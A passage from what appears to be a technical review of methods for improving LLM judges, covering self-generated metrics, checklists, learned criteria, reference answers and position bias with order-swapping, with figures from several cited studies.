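When GPT-4 scored each answer separately instead of comparing them, the metrics raised its accuracy on the neighbouring instructions by a similar amount, from 78.0% to 82.8%. Accuracy on the unhelpful answers did not change, and the adversarial average rose only from 80.8% to 81.2%. The metrics also led to fewer ties, with GPT-4 giving the two answers different scores on 86.9% of adversarial pairs, up from 81.7%.

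### Specific questions and general aspects

Liu and colleagues tested self-generated metrics on their 25 open models. The table compares the results with those for the two forms of judging by quality aspects, using average accuracy in per cent. The last column shows Krippendorff's alpha, their measure of consistency, averaged over the four datasets.

| Strategy | Natural | Adversarial | MT-Bench | InstruSum | Alpha |
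|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt with rules | 74.7 | 53.5 | 70.7 | 66.0 | 46.0 |
| Self-generated metrics | 75.8 | 56.2 | 70.7 | 65.7 | 46.0 |
| Quality aspects, one call for each | 77.1 | 42.3 | 72.5 | 62.3 | 51.4 |
| Quality aspects, all in one call | 69.6 | 40.8 | 70.5 | 62.4 | 44.2 |

The metrics' gains on the two LLMBar sets are statistically significant, but the small changes on MT-Bench and InstruSum are not. One possible reason for the lack of a gain on InstruSum is that each instruction already states a specific requirement for the summary, so a question that restates it adds little.

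The average gain of 2.7 points on the adversarial pairs also depends on the weaker models. The best score any of the 25 models reached on those pairs was 82.1% with the metrics and 83.1% with the plain prompt. On the other three datasets, the best score was about a point higher with the metrics.

Judging each aspect in a separate call gave the best average of all 15 strategies on the natural pairs and on MT-Bench. On the adversarial pairs, the judges chose the wrong answer more consistently than with the plain prompt. Their accuracy was far lower, while their consistency (alpha) rose from 47.3 to 51.9.

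This is probably because general criteria favor polished answers. Suppose a judge compares the two password answers on accuracy, clarity, completeness and how well they follow the instruction. They tie on accuracy. The four-step answer is clearer because of its layout and more complete because of its detail, while the one-sentence answer is better only at following the instruction. A judge that weighs the four criteria equally will choose the four-step answer. The same procedure helps on ordinary pairs because the clearer, more complete answer is usually the better one.

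Self-generated metrics avoid much of this problem because the judge derives them from the instruction and lists the most important one first. But a judge that uses aspects also writes out a comparison on each one, while a judge that uses metrics gives its verdict directly. Liu and colleagues did not test the effect of this difference separately from the effect of the criteria.

### Generated checklists

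A checklist makes the judge answer a set of questions before it gives a verdict. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write yes-or-no checklists in six ways. The simplest prompt asked for concrete items tied to the essential requirements of the task. Two others made the list half as long or one and a half times as long. The remaining three had GPT-4o criticise and rewrite its list, asked for items that anticipate possible answers, or reused a prompt from earlier research.

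The anticipating version produced the most specific items. For the task "Compute the derivative of 2x² + 5x", one item asked whether the response simplified the derivative correctly to 4x + 5. Such an item works much like a reference answer, so a mistake by GPT-4o in writing it would carry over into the judgment.

Eight models then served as judges, from 7-billion-parameter open models to GPT-4o. Each marked every checklist item "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and then gave an overall verdict. GPT-4o was the only judge that applied criteria it had written itself. Furuhashi and colleagues compared these verdicts with the ones the same judges gave without a checklist, after writing a short reason.

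The comparison test's 885 pairs comprised all of LLMBar's sets and 466 more pairs that LLMBar's team had adapted from three other datasets, so its results do not measure accuracy on the adversarial pairs alone. Six of the eight judges were less accurate without a checklist than in any other setting, though small models gained only slightly from having one. No way of writing the checklist was best for all judges, and GPT-4o did worse with a self-revised checklist than with none.

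Furuhashi and colleagues also tried using a checklist only for difficult cases. Each judge gave ten verdicts per pair, five in each order, and received the checklist only if enough of the ten disagreed with the majority. With a threshold of three, a 7–3 split would trigger the checklist but a 9–1 split would not. Using the checklist selectively made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist method, and often worked better than both using one for every pair and never using one.

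A split vote is a poor warning sign for the error that matters most here, because a judge that prefers the polished answer in all ten verdicts produces no split, so it never receives the checklist. Many of the errors that GPT-4 made in both answer orders on LLMBar's adversarial pairs would probably go unnoticed.

In the scoring test, the judges rated 250 answers from 1 to 5. The answers came from InFoBench, a test of instruction following in which three experts had scored every answer. Using checklists selectively made no significant difference in any of the 48 combinations.

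To find out which checklist items help, Furuhashi and colleagues removed them one at a time and had the smallest Qwen model, with 7 billion parameters, judge again. In checklists that had moved the model's scores away from human scores, removing an item brought them closer for about 42% of the LLMBar items and 41% of the InFoBench items. The effect of a single item was usually small. The team read a sample of these harmful items and judged more than 85% of them usable, and 77% of the usable ones matched criteria that people had written.

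Furuhashi and colleagues conclude that human evaluation is itself inconsistent. That is plausible for InFoBench, where the experts' scores correlated at only 0.353 on the easy tasks and 0.519 on the hard ones. Inconsistency explains less for LLMBar, which has clear right answers. A reasonable item may still hurt there because both answers satisfy it, or because the wrong answer is more polished and satisfies it more visibly.

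The checklists that people and GPT-4o wrote for InFoBench shared more than half of their items. The items that only people wrote tended to concern output format. Format requirements, such as "in one sentence", are where a polished answer is likely to fail, so omitting them matters more than the number of missing items suggests.

### Criteria learned from past mistakes

The methods so far derive criteria from an instruction, but Auto-Prompt Ensemble derives them from the judge's errors. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Auto-Prompt Ensemble for LLM Judge* that judges fail more often because they don't realise a quality matters than because they can't assess it. Their method looks for the missing qualities in cases that people have labelled.

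1. GPT-4o judged 500 pairs from Skywork Reward Preference, a collection of human preferences, and disagreed with the human label on 92.
2. For each of these failures, GPT-4o proposed a criterion with a scoring guide. If adding the criterion to the prompt corrected the verdict, the criterion stayed as a candidate. If not, GPT-4o tried again, up to ten times. This gave 88 candidates.
3. The team dropped every candidate that did not produce clearly different scores for the two answers, which left 40. They tested each of these on all 92 failures and kept the 16 that corrected the most.
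4. To judge a new pair, GPT-4o gives a plain verdict, and then each of the 16 criteria contributes one vote. The votes replace the plain verdict only if one answer leads by more than four, which requires at least 11 of the 16 votes. The team set this threshold on another 200 labelled pairs.

Together, the 16 criteria corrected 84.8% of the original failures. That figure is probably too high, because the team chose the criteria using the same 92 cases, and a judge that picks between two answers can get a case right by chance if it has ten attempts.

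Li and colleagues ran the stronger test on data that played no part in writing the criteria, six groups of pairs from the original RewardBench. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which GPT-4o agreed with the human labels.

| Group | Plain prompt | 16 criteria, always applied | 16 criteria, with the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 71.6 | 87.8 | 85.2 |
| Do-Not-Answer | 71.2 | 77.0 | 74.8 |
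| AlpacaEval | 96.6 | 77.2 | 92.8 |
| MT-Bench | 95.2 | 90.5 | 95.2 |
| XSTest | 94.8 | 95.3 | 96.0 |
| Refusals | 97.0 | 86.0 | 95.0 |
| All six | 87.2 | 86.8 | 90.5 |

When GPT-4o always followed the learned criteria, it gained 16.2 points on LLMBar and lost 19.4 on AlpacaEval. Judging by general aspects did the opposite, helping on ordinary pairs and failing on adversarial ones. The learned criteria come from cases where the judge's usual preference was wrong, so they presumably work against that preference even where it is right. Accuracy on adversarial pairs also seems to depend more on what the criteria reward than on whether the judge weighs several of them, because the learned criteria helped there even though each one produced a separate vote.

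The threshold recovers most of the losses, though AlpacaEval and Refusals stay below the plain prompt. A majority vote over 16 judgments with fixed, general criteria reached only 87.4% overall, so repetition alone does not explain the gain from the learned criteria. The learned criteria also helped other judges. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B rose from 63.7% to 72.6% on LLMBar with criteria learned entirely from GPT-4o's mistakes.

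Auto-Prompt Ensemble's gain on LLMBar is measured against a plain prompt, which is a weak baseline. In Liu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o with LLMBar's three short, fixed rules reached 84.5% on the adversarial pairs, the harder part of the benchmark. The two tests aren't matched, but the rules may achieve much of what Auto-Prompt Ensemble achieves with 17 judgments per pair and 700 labelled examples. Li and colleagues did not test adding the learned criteria to the rules.

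Their claim that judges mainly overlook the relevant criterion fits these results but doesn't explain every failure. The results on Precise IF suggest that a judge can identify the relevant criterion and still be unable to check it.

### Criteria that never reach the list

When the judge writes the criteria, it can miss a requirement before judging begins, either by not thinking of it or by thinking of it but leaving it out of a short list. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, measured both kinds of omission on legal due diligence, in which lawyers review documents before a company signs a deal.

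They used tasks for which experienced professionals had written a list of criteria. One task is to write a memo on a vendor from eight documents, including a draft contract and internal emails. One of its 73 criteria is whether the executive summary gives the total contract value of $43.2 million. The team developed their method on 16 tasks and tested it on four others, which had 58 to 73 criteria each.

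GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, wrote the candidate criteria without seeing the professionals' list. It worked through the documents in several ways, such as taking the contract provisions one at a time or following a person or company across documents. This produced 336 to 478 candidates per task, which covered 87.6% of the professionals' criteria on average.

Four hundred criteria are too many to judge a memo against, so the team ranked the candidates and kept the top 60, which covered only 34.9%. Even the top 200 covered only 72.2%. To check whether 60 could be enough, the team also selected 60 using the professionals' list, and these covered the full 87.6%. The model had therefore written most of the important criteria, but the ranking had discarded many of them.

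The ranking favoured candidates that closely resembled others in the pool, on the assumption that a model repeats what matters. A requirement that appears only once, such as a single figure in a summary, ranks low even if a professional would insist on it. Compared with keeping every candidate, the similarity ranking raised F1 by 0.066, while having a language model prune the list lowered it by 0.098. F1 combines how many of the professionals' criteria the list covers with how many of the list's items match one of those criteria.

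These numbers come from four tasks in one field, and a language model decided whether two criteria matched, with no human check. Karkehabadi and colleagues did not measure how the missing criteria affected a judge's verdicts. The gap may be a different size for short questions. Most LLMBar instructions have few requirements, and three questions can cover them. Writing criteria gets harder as the number of requirements grows, because the model must decide which ones to leave out.

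How much a missing criterion matters depends on the judging prompt. In LLMBar's version, the judge still sees the instruction and the rules, so it can notice a requirement that its questions omit. A judge that only marks items as "met" or "not met" cannot correct for the omission because, as Karkehabadi and colleagues write, "an evaluator cannot apply a criterion absent from its rubric."

The judge can also only write criteria for requirements it has seen. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a system revised its answers using feedback from a judge that had not seen the constraints on them. The revised answers followed instructions less well than the originals, and the loss grew with each round. It persisted when the judge saw the user's request without the constraints. Only 32 of the paper's 81 tested predictions met the bar set in advance, but this loss also appeared with judges from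 a second model family.

In the password example, the one-sentence limit might come from an app's standing instructions instead of the user's message. If the criteria-writing call contains only the user's question, the judge may well list "Does the answer cover every step?" as a criterion, and the four-step answer will win. The call should therefore include every instruction the answers had to follow. A person can also read the list before judging starts and add what is missing, which takes seconds for three questions.

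## Reference answers

A reference answer gives the judge an actual answer to compare the candidates with, rather than only a description of what a good answer must do. The judge, a stronger model or a person can write it. References have helped most on questions with one right answer. They can lower the judge's accuracy when many answers would be acceptable or when the reference is wrong.

### Writing the reference and using it

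In the self-generated version that Zeng and colleagues tested, the judge first receives only the instruction and answers it, under a standing prompt to respond concisely. In a second call, it receives the usual comparison prompt with rules, plus its own answer under a heading that attributes it to "a strong AI assistant", even when the judge is a weak model. As with metrics, the judge gives only its verdict.

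For the password question, the first call might produce "Select 'Forgot password' on the login page, then open the link in the email." The one-sentence candidate resembles this reference far more than the four-step candidate does. But if the judge ignores the length limit in the first call and writes five numbered steps, the reference resembles the wrong candidate and makes the usual error more likely.

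A user can also supply the reference. A stronger model can write it once, and a cheaper judge can then compare any number of candidates with it. A person can also write it. A support team, for example, may already have an approved sentence on resetting passwords. The second call stays the same. Because one reference serves every candidate and both orders, this adds one answer per instruction and a slightly longer prompt for each verdict.

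### The first test, on mathematics

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) proposed this method in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They found that GPT-4 misgraded answers to some elementary math questions that it could solve when asked separately, because the candidates' wrong answers misled it. They first had GPT-4 solve each problem before grading, within the same call, but it often repeated the same mistake as the candidates. So they had GPT-4 solve each problem in a separate call, without seeing the candidates' answers, and then gave it that solution as a reference for grading.

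"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" reports a test of reference answers on 10 math questions, each answered by two weak models, LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders, which gave 20 verdicts, and a verdict counted as a failure if GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer as correct. It failed 14 times with the default prompt, 6 times when it also solved the problem in the same call, and 3 times when given a reference answer. The drop from 14 to 3 is large even for such a small test, but the difference between 6 and 3 could easily be chance.

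These figures are a poor guide to how often current judges make such mistakes. But writing the reference answer in a separate call still keeps the candidate answers from influencing it, just as having a judge write its metrics before it reads the answers does for the metrics. The Arena-Hard prompt lacks this protection because the judge writes its own answer after seeing both candidates.

### GPT-4's results on LLMBar

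The table shows GPT-4's results on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, in per cent. Every row uses the rules. Zeng and colleagues report the first and third columns of figures, and the other two are calculated from their numbers.

| Added to the rules | Accuracy, mean of four groups | Accuracy, all pairs equal | Positional agreement | Wrong in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.8 | 81.0 | 91.0 | 15 |
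| Metrics | 82.0 | 83.4 | 88.3 | 12 |
| Reference | 82.6 | 82.8 | 88.0 | 11 |
| Metrics and reference | 82.8 | 84.5 | 88.2 | 11 |

The reference alone gained 1.8 points, or 11 more correct verdicts out of 638. Adding metrics to the reference added only another 0.2 points by the published average, but 1.7 points with every pair weighted equally. The second figure is higher because the combination did best on the largest group, where the wrong answer responds to a neighbouring instruction. It reached 85.4% on that group, compared with 80.6% for the reference alone.

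The reference helped most on the handmade pairs, where accuracy rose from 80.4% to 84.8%. In the Catalonia example, a reference that mentions the referendum makes it easier to notice that the polished paragraph omits it. On the unhelpful answers written by GPT-4, the reference made no difference. On the natural pairs, accuracy stayed at 95.5% with the reference and rose to 96.0% with both additions, a difference of one verdict.

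With a reference answer, GPT-4 chose the wrong answer in both orders less often, but its verdicts depended more on the order. On the adversarial pairs, a reference lowered positional agreement, the rate at which a judge gives the same verdict in both orders, for all six judges that Zeng and colleagues tested. The drop ranged from 2.0 points for PaLM 2 to 12.9 points for the March 2023 version of ChatGPT. Accuracy rose by 1.1 to 4.4 points for five of the six judges and fell by 0.4 points for Falcon 180B.

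A reference from a stronger model made a much larger difference to Prometheus, a 13-billion-parameter model trained specifically to rate answers. Zeng and colleagues had it score LLMBar's answers from 1 to 5, with and without a reference from GPT-4. The reference raised its accuracy from 68.0% to 73.5% on the natural pairs and from 47.7% to 59.7% on the adversarial ones.

### Harder cases: odd requests and unfamiliar arithmetic

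Zeng and colleagues also built several small sets to find out where even GPT-4 fails. For one set, they took an instruction with a helpful and an unhelpful answer, then added a prefix asking for an unhelpful response, so the unhelpful answer became the right one.

Two other sets use the same two-digit additions, one in base 10 and the other in base 9, where digits run from 0 to 8. In base 9, 75 + 48 is 134. The wrong candidate answer is presented as base-9 work but carries as in base 10, which gives 123. In the base-10 set, 123 is right and 134 is wrong.

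The table compares accuracy in per cent with the rules alone ("rules") and with metrics and a self-generated reference added ("both").

| Judge | Unhelpful answer requested: rules | Both | Base 10: rules | Both | Base 9: rules | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97.5 | 98.3 | 63.9 | 94.4 | 21.3 | 93.5 |
| PaLM 2 | 80.5 | 87.3 | 46.3 | 92.6 | 55.6 | 52.8 |
| ChatGPT (June 2023) | 20.3 | 69.5 | 50.0 | 71.3 | 50.0 | 46.3 |
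| ChatGPT (March 2023) | 84.7 | 83.9 | 50.0 | 51.9 | 50.9 | 48.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 5.9 | 16.1 | 49.1 | 48.1 | 50.9 | 65.7 |
| Falcon 180B | 9.3 | 25.4 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

Many of the scores near 50% come from judges that chose by position. With the rules alone, the June version of ChatGPT had a positional agreement of 0% on both kinds of addition, so it picked the same position every time.

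PaLM 2 gained 46 points in base 10 and none in base 9. One would expect this if the model can add reliably in base 10 but not in base 9, because it has to add correctly to write a correct reference.

GPT-4's gain of 72 points in base 9 is harder to explain. Zeng and colleagues chose problems that GPT-4 solved after seeing 16 worked examples but got wrong with four or fewer, so its own reference, written without examples, should usually have been wrong. Perhaps the different prompt led it to the right answer more often, or it checked the base because of one of its metrics. Zeng and colleagues tested only the combination on these sets, not the reference alone, so the gain is weak evidence for references.

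The combination helped GPT-4 much less on pairs with a wording constraint than on the additions. A judge can't tell from a reference without the letter "f" whether a candidate contains that letter.

### References across 25 open models

Liu and colleagues tested both kinds of model-written reference. In one strategy, each of their 25 open models wrote its own reference, and in another, GPT-4o wrote the reference for every judge. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. The last column gives Krippendorff's alpha, averaged over the four datasets.

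| Strategy | Natural | Adversarial | MT-Bench | InstruSum | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt with rules | 74.7 | 53.5 | 70.7 | 66.0 | 46.0 |
| Self-generated reference | 76.2 | 57.5 | 69.4 | 65.2 | 41.1 |
| Reference from GPT-4o | 76.7 | 58.0 | 70.1 | 66.0 | 42.5 |
| Metrics and self-generated reference | 76.6 | 58.3 | 70.0 | 65.6 | 46.0 |

All three kinds of reference prompt produced statistically significant gains on both LLMBar sets. On MT-Bench and InstruSum, the self-generated reference caused small but significant losses, while the GPT-4o reference made no significant difference.

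On the adversarial pairs, the judges did only half a point better with GPT-4o's references than with their own, although several of the 25 models are so weak that their references must often have been poor. One possible reason is that many wrong answers in this set respond to a different question, so even a poor reference that addresses the right question may be enough for a judge to spot them.

References also made the verdicts less consistent when the order of the candidates changed. With self-generated references, alpha fell on all four datasets, most on InstruSum (from 32.4 to 24.9). Adding metrics to the reference brought average alpha back to the baseline's 46.0. Liu and colleagues don't explain the drop. A judge with a reference has to weigh three texts instead of two, so the order may influence its verdict more when both candidates resemble the reference about equally.

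The average losses on MT-Bench and InstruSum do not apply to the best judges. On MT-Bench, the highest score among the 25 models was 83.2% with a self-generated reference and 82.5% with the plain prompt. On the adversarial pairs, Llama 3.1 405B's score rose from 83.1% to 87.8% with GPT-4o's references, which is higher than the 84.5% that GPT-4o itself reached with the rules.

### When a reference should help

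A reference answer lets a judge mostly compare candidates against it, instead of working out what a right answer would contain while reading them. This should help when an instruction has one right answer and the writer of the reference can produce it. For example, if the instruction asks for the surface area of a cube with side 4, a reference of "96" is enough to reject a response that gives only the general formula.

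Comparing answers with a reference can mislead a judge in two situations. The first is when an instruction has many good answers. MT-Bench includes a request for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and a good post may share nothing with the reference except its subject. A judge that rewards similarity will then prefer a candidate that happens to mention the same beaches. The second is when the judge makes a mistake in its own reference. If it calculates the cube's surface area as 144, it may reject the correct 96 in both orders.

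The averages from Liu and colleagues fit this account, since references helped on LLMBar but not on the conversations and summaries. The fit is loose, though, because LLMBar's natural set also includes open requests, such as one for an imaginative prediction of what happens when a chicken walks into a library. Studies that compare judges by how well they can answer the questions, or that change only the reference, provide better evidence.

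### Judges that write a wrong reference

In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested reference answers that judges write themselves, using 11 judges and 21 tasks. Each judge marked single answers from weaker models as correct or incorrect. In the baseline, judges reasoned step by step without a reference and were too lenient. The share of answers they marked correct exceeded the true share by an average of 11 to 22 percentage points, depending on the judge.

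The alternative was to give the judge its own earlier answer as a reference. On MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, this beat the baseline for judges that answered more than half of the questions correctly. Lin and colleagues expect the threshold to differ on other datasets, but the benefit depends on the judge's own ability, as the account predicts.

Lin and colleagues also measured how strongly a judge's success at answering a question correlates with its success at judging other models' answers to it, controlling for whether those answers were correct. In the baseline, the correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and dataset. When judges used their own answers as references, it was above 0.5 in 22 of the 33. Lin and colleagues present this as an advantage, because users can then pick a judge by how well it answers questions. However,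 a judge's wrong answers also lead to wrong verdicts more often. The researchers acknowledge that a judge may reject a correct answer only because it differs from its own mistaken one.

Their test covers single answers that are either right or wrong. They leave open whether the method works as well for comparisons, so the 50% threshold does not transfer to LLMBar's pairs.

### Judges that receive a wrong reference

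*Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) tests judges that check the values an AI agent passes to a software tool, such as the date in a booking request. Its method derives a reference from the full interaction history. With this reference, every judge became better at telling right values from wrong ones on all the benchmarks. Giving the judges more context or letting them think for longer did not produce the same gains.

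The study then replaced the value in the reference with a plausible wrong one and left the rest of the text unchanged. On two benchmarks, where the wrong values came from real models, all four judges accepted correct values 15 to 57 percentage points less often and wrong values 20 to 58 points more often. The chance that a judge rated a random correct value above a random wrong one fell from 92–100% to 43–78%, where guessing would give 50%.

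The effect was different on a third benchmark, where a fixed rule generated the wrong values and the judges accepted at most 11% of them even without a reference. These values may have been so easy to recognise as wrong that a misleading reference could not make them convincing.

*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaces correct references in question answering with wrong ones and finds that judges often fail to follow a reference that conflicts with what they learned in training. The study counts this as a failure because the judges' task was to mark answers against the reference regardless of their own beliefs. The same tendency would protect a user whose reference contains an error, but it would harm a user whose reference is correct and unusual. For example, if a company has replaced its "Forgot password" link with a code sent by phone, a judge might still favor the answer with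 the familiar link, even when the reference describes the new procedure.

*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) reviews such findings and concludes that how far a model follows a signal in its prompt depends on the task and the signal's form. Prior knowledge is probably part of the reason. A judge cannot know from training which date a particular customer wanted, so the reference is its most convenient evidence, whereas it already knows many of the facts in question-answering tests.

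This matters most for self-generated references. A judge's own answer comes from its training, so it rarely conflicts with what the judge learned there. Judges' resistance to other people's errors is therefore unlikely to protect them from their own. A warning in the prompt may not solve this either. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* cites work in which judges shown earlier scores moved toward them even when told to disregard them, although a score is a different signal from a reference answer.

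### What a correct reference leaves open

*LiveBench* (2024), which introduced a test for language models, found that GPT-4 Turbo made far too many errors when it judged answers to competition mathematics and logic puzzles. A judge with access to the correct answer can usually, but not always, tell whether an answer is right, although the paper says it "of course" could.

*Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (2025) includes a manual check of 100 verdicts on mathematics answers from each of three judges that had been given the correct answer. Google's Gemma 2 27B wrongly accepted answers at a rate of 15%, and GPT-4o wrongly rejected them at a rate of 10%. Gemini 1.5 Pro did best, with 4% wrongly accepted and none wrongly rejected. Every error involved units, which some judges treated more strictly than others.

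Human references raise a similar problem with detail. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) uses a judge to mark answers to questions about Korean statutes against official answers. The judge agreed with human evaluators in 88.3% of cases, but it tended to treat short official answers as complete and penalise responses that gave more specific details. It also passed some generic answers that left out a necessary name, such as the ministry responsible.

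Extra detail is thus harmless in the legal answers but a fault in the password answer, and a judge can't tell from a reference alone which case applies. Penalizing detail may even account for part of the benefit of references on LLMBar. Zeng and colleagues had judges write concise references, which would favor the plainer candidate, and that candidate is usually the right one in the adversarial set. No one has tested how much the length of the reference contributes.

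The prompt should therefore state which features of the reference an answer must match. For the password question, a user could add: "The reference shows a correct procedure. An answer may use different words or another valid procedure, but it must be exactly one sentence long." The user should also check that the reference is one sentence long. For open requests like the blog post, the evidence favors leaving the reference out, unless the reference helps in a test on the user's own cases.

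## Swapping the order and combining several verdicts

A judge can give different verdicts on the same two answers, either because their order changed or because a language model chooses its words by random sampling. A user can reduce this inconsistency by collecting several verdicts and combining them. The user can average the verdicts from both orders, or have the judge resolve any contradiction between them, a method called "swap and synthesize". With repeated voting, the user samples several verdicts on the same prompt and takes the majority or the mean. Swapping the order makes a judge far more consistent but only slightly more accurate. Voting also raises accuracy, but the gain varies widely between tests, partly because they treat ties differently.

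### Position bias in recent judges

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favor an answer because of its place in the prompt. LLMBar's instruction to ignore answer order barely reduced this bias, which persists in newer models.

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured position bias in 21 judges on MT-Bench pairs. Each pair was shown in both orders, so an unbiased judge should choose the first position in half of its verdicts. The paper measured how far each judge was from half. The difference was 0.002 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model from Alibaba. Qwen therefore chose one of the two positions in about 69% of its verdicts. If it never declared a tie, its two verdicts disagreed on at least 38% of the pairs. Reasoning models and the strongest models had less position bias than small, cheap ones, but still had some.

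This measure misses contradictions that cancel out. A judge that picks whichever answer comes first on ten pairs, and whichever comes second on ten others, scores a perfect 0 even though its verdict changes with the order on all 20. Its positional agreement would be 0%.

*BayesJudge* (2026) counts contradictions directly on SummEval's news summaries. The table shows how many pairs, excluding ties, each judge decided inconsistently when the order changed. Pairs not counted in the last two columns followed neither pattern.

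| Judge | Inconsistent pairs | Chose the second position both times | Chose the first position both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 794 | 1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 329 | 273 | 27 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 142 | 68 | 38 |

GPT-4o mini instead favored the first answer in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), giving it most of the verdicts on 21 of 29 questions. GPT-4.1 mini looked more balanced, favoring the first answer on 17, but position had a significant effect on 24 questions for both judges. The direction of the bias evidently depends on the task or the prompt as well as the model, so a user cannot measure the bias once and subtract the same amount everywhere.

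Position matters most when the two answers are close in quality, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). *DIAL* (2026) also notes that how much order affects the verdict depends on the judge, the task and the difficulty of the comparison. In the password example, order is most likely to decide the verdict if the judge gives the length limit and the extra detail about equal weight.

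Scoring one answer at a time removes the effect of answer order, but other order effects remain. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) examines how the order of the possible scores and the order of multiple criteria in the prompt affect six open models with 9 to 120 billion parameters. To counter the effect of score order, it runs the prompt with several orderings in which each score appears equally often in each position. For a scale from 1 to 5, five orderings are enough.

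### Averaging both orders

For comparisons, the equivalent remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and give the preferred answer half a win each time. An answer that wins in both orders gets a full win, and contradictory verdicts amount to a tie, which is how Zeng and colleagues suggest treating them.

Judging each pair in both orders keeps position bias from deciding a model comparison. Suppose a team uses Claude Haiku 4.5 to compare an old model with a new one and always lists the new model's answer second. If the judge favors the second answer, the new model could win clearly without being any better. With both orders, each model gains equally from the favored position.

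Averaging the verdicts from both orders gives the user the accuracy reported in this reference, because those figures already average the two orders. With a single order, accuracy can be higher or lower depending on where the right answer appears. To exceed the reported accuracy, the judge has to choose correctly on the pairs where its verdicts conflict.

### Swap and synthesize

Zeng and colleagues designed this strategy to make that choice.

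1. The judge compares the answers in their original order. It writes a short explanation and then its verdict, a format known as chain of thought.
2. It does the same with the order swapped, without seeing its earlier explanation.
3. If the verdicts match, that is the result. If they conflict, a third call presents the instruction, both answers and both explanations as a debate between two assistants, repeats the rules, and asks for a final choice.

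Before the third call, the program has to relabel one explanation so that "Output (a)" means the same answer throughout. GPT-4's verdicts conflicted on about 12% of the adversarial pairs, so the strategy averaged only slightly more than two calls per pair.

For the password question, the judge might praise the one-sentence answer in one order for doing exactly what the user asked, then praise the four-step answer in the other order for its clear layout. The third call includes both explanations, and the rules put following the instruction first.

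### The most that swapping can gain

Every pair falls into one of three groups. Let R be the share of pairs the judge gets right in both orders, W the share it gets wrong in both, and C the share on which it contradicts itself. A contradictory pair has one right verdict and one wrong one, so:

accuracy = R + C/2

positional agreement = R + W = 100% − C

A perfect third call would settle every contradiction correctly and turn all of C into right verdicts. It would not change W, because the judge never reconsiders pairs on which its verdicts match. The highest accuracy that swapping can reach is therefore:

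ceiling = R + C = accuracy + (100% − agreement)/2

With chain of thought, GPT-4 was 76.6% accurate on the adversarial pairs and agreed with itself on 87.6% of them. It contradicted itself on the other 12.4%, so swapping could raise its accuracy by at most 6.2 points, to 82.8%. Swap and synthesize raised accuracy to 80.1% and agreement to 96.0%, but GPT-4 was still more accurate, at 80.8%, with the rules alone and no explanation. The strategy starts from a lower accuracy because GPT-4 judged less accurately when it wrote an explanation first.

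The table repeats the calculation for all six judges on the adversarial pairs, in per cent. Every column includes the rules.

| Judge | Rules alone | Chain of thought | Agreement | Ceiling | Swap and synthesize | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80.8 | 76.6 | 87.6 | 82.8 | 80.1 | 96.0 |
| PaLM 2 | 65.2 | 55.1 | 39.6 | 85.3 | 63.2 | 85.5 |
| Falcon 180B | 51.4 | 50.4 | 11.5 | 94.7 | 47.8 | 33.6 |
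| ChatGPT (March 2023) | 40.5 | 36.3 | 46.2 | 63.2 | 39.9 | 68.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 37.1 | 39.0 | 50.6 | 63.7 | 36.7 | 57.4 |
| ChatGPT (June 2023) | 30.6 | 33.2 | 53.0 | 56.7 | 33.3 | 80.1 |

GPT-4 resolved most of its contradictions correctly. The share of pairs it got right in both orders rose from 70.4% to 78.1%, while the share it got wrong in both barely changed, from 17.2% to 17.9%. The other 4% of pairs are still contradictory, probably because the third call also has to list the answers in some order.

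Weaker judges had far more room to improve but gained little or lost accuracy. The June version of ChatGPT contradicted itself on 47% of the pairs, so swapping could have added up to 23.5 points, but it added only 0.1. The share of pairs it got right in both orders rose from about 10% to 23%, but the share it got wrong in both rose from about 43% to 57%. When it resolved a contradiction, it was right about half the time, so its accuracy barely changed. Falcon 180B and Llama 2 70B resolved contradictions less accurately than that and lost accuracy overall. Only the June version of ChatGPT scored higher with swap and synthesize than with the rules alone, and its accuracy was still well below chance.

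Zeng and colleagues also had the judge write an explanation in the third call. With this change, GPT-4 scored 80.3%, and PaLM 2 fell from 63.2% to 59.6%.

The limits of swapping are clearest on the extra pairs with a wording constraint, such as a letter the answer must avoid. GPT-4 chose the same answer in both orders on 71.9% of these pairs with chain of thought and 96.6% with swap and synthesize, but its accuracy rose only from 40.4% to 47.8%. With swap and synthesize, it chose the wrong answer in both orders on about half of the pairs.

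Liu and colleagues found the same gap between consistency and accuracy with their 25 open models. Averaged over four datasets, swap and synthesize raised Krippendorff's alpha from 46.0 with the plain prompt to 86.5, by far the highest of their 15 strategies. Accuracy rose from 66.2% to 66.8%. The accuracy gain is statistically significant overall, but on only one individual dataset, the adversarial pairs.

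Chain of thought is again the fairer comparison, with an accuracy of 65.6% and an alpha of 41.7. If a judge picks each of the two answers about equally often, that alpha corresponds to contradictions on roughly 29% of pairs. Swapping could therefore have added more than 14 points to accuracy, but it added 1.2. The strongest models did better than the average suggests. With swap and synthesize, Llama 3.1 405B reached 98.0% on the natural pairs, the best result of any of the 375 judges on that dataset, compared with 94.0% for the plain prompt.

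### Repeated voting

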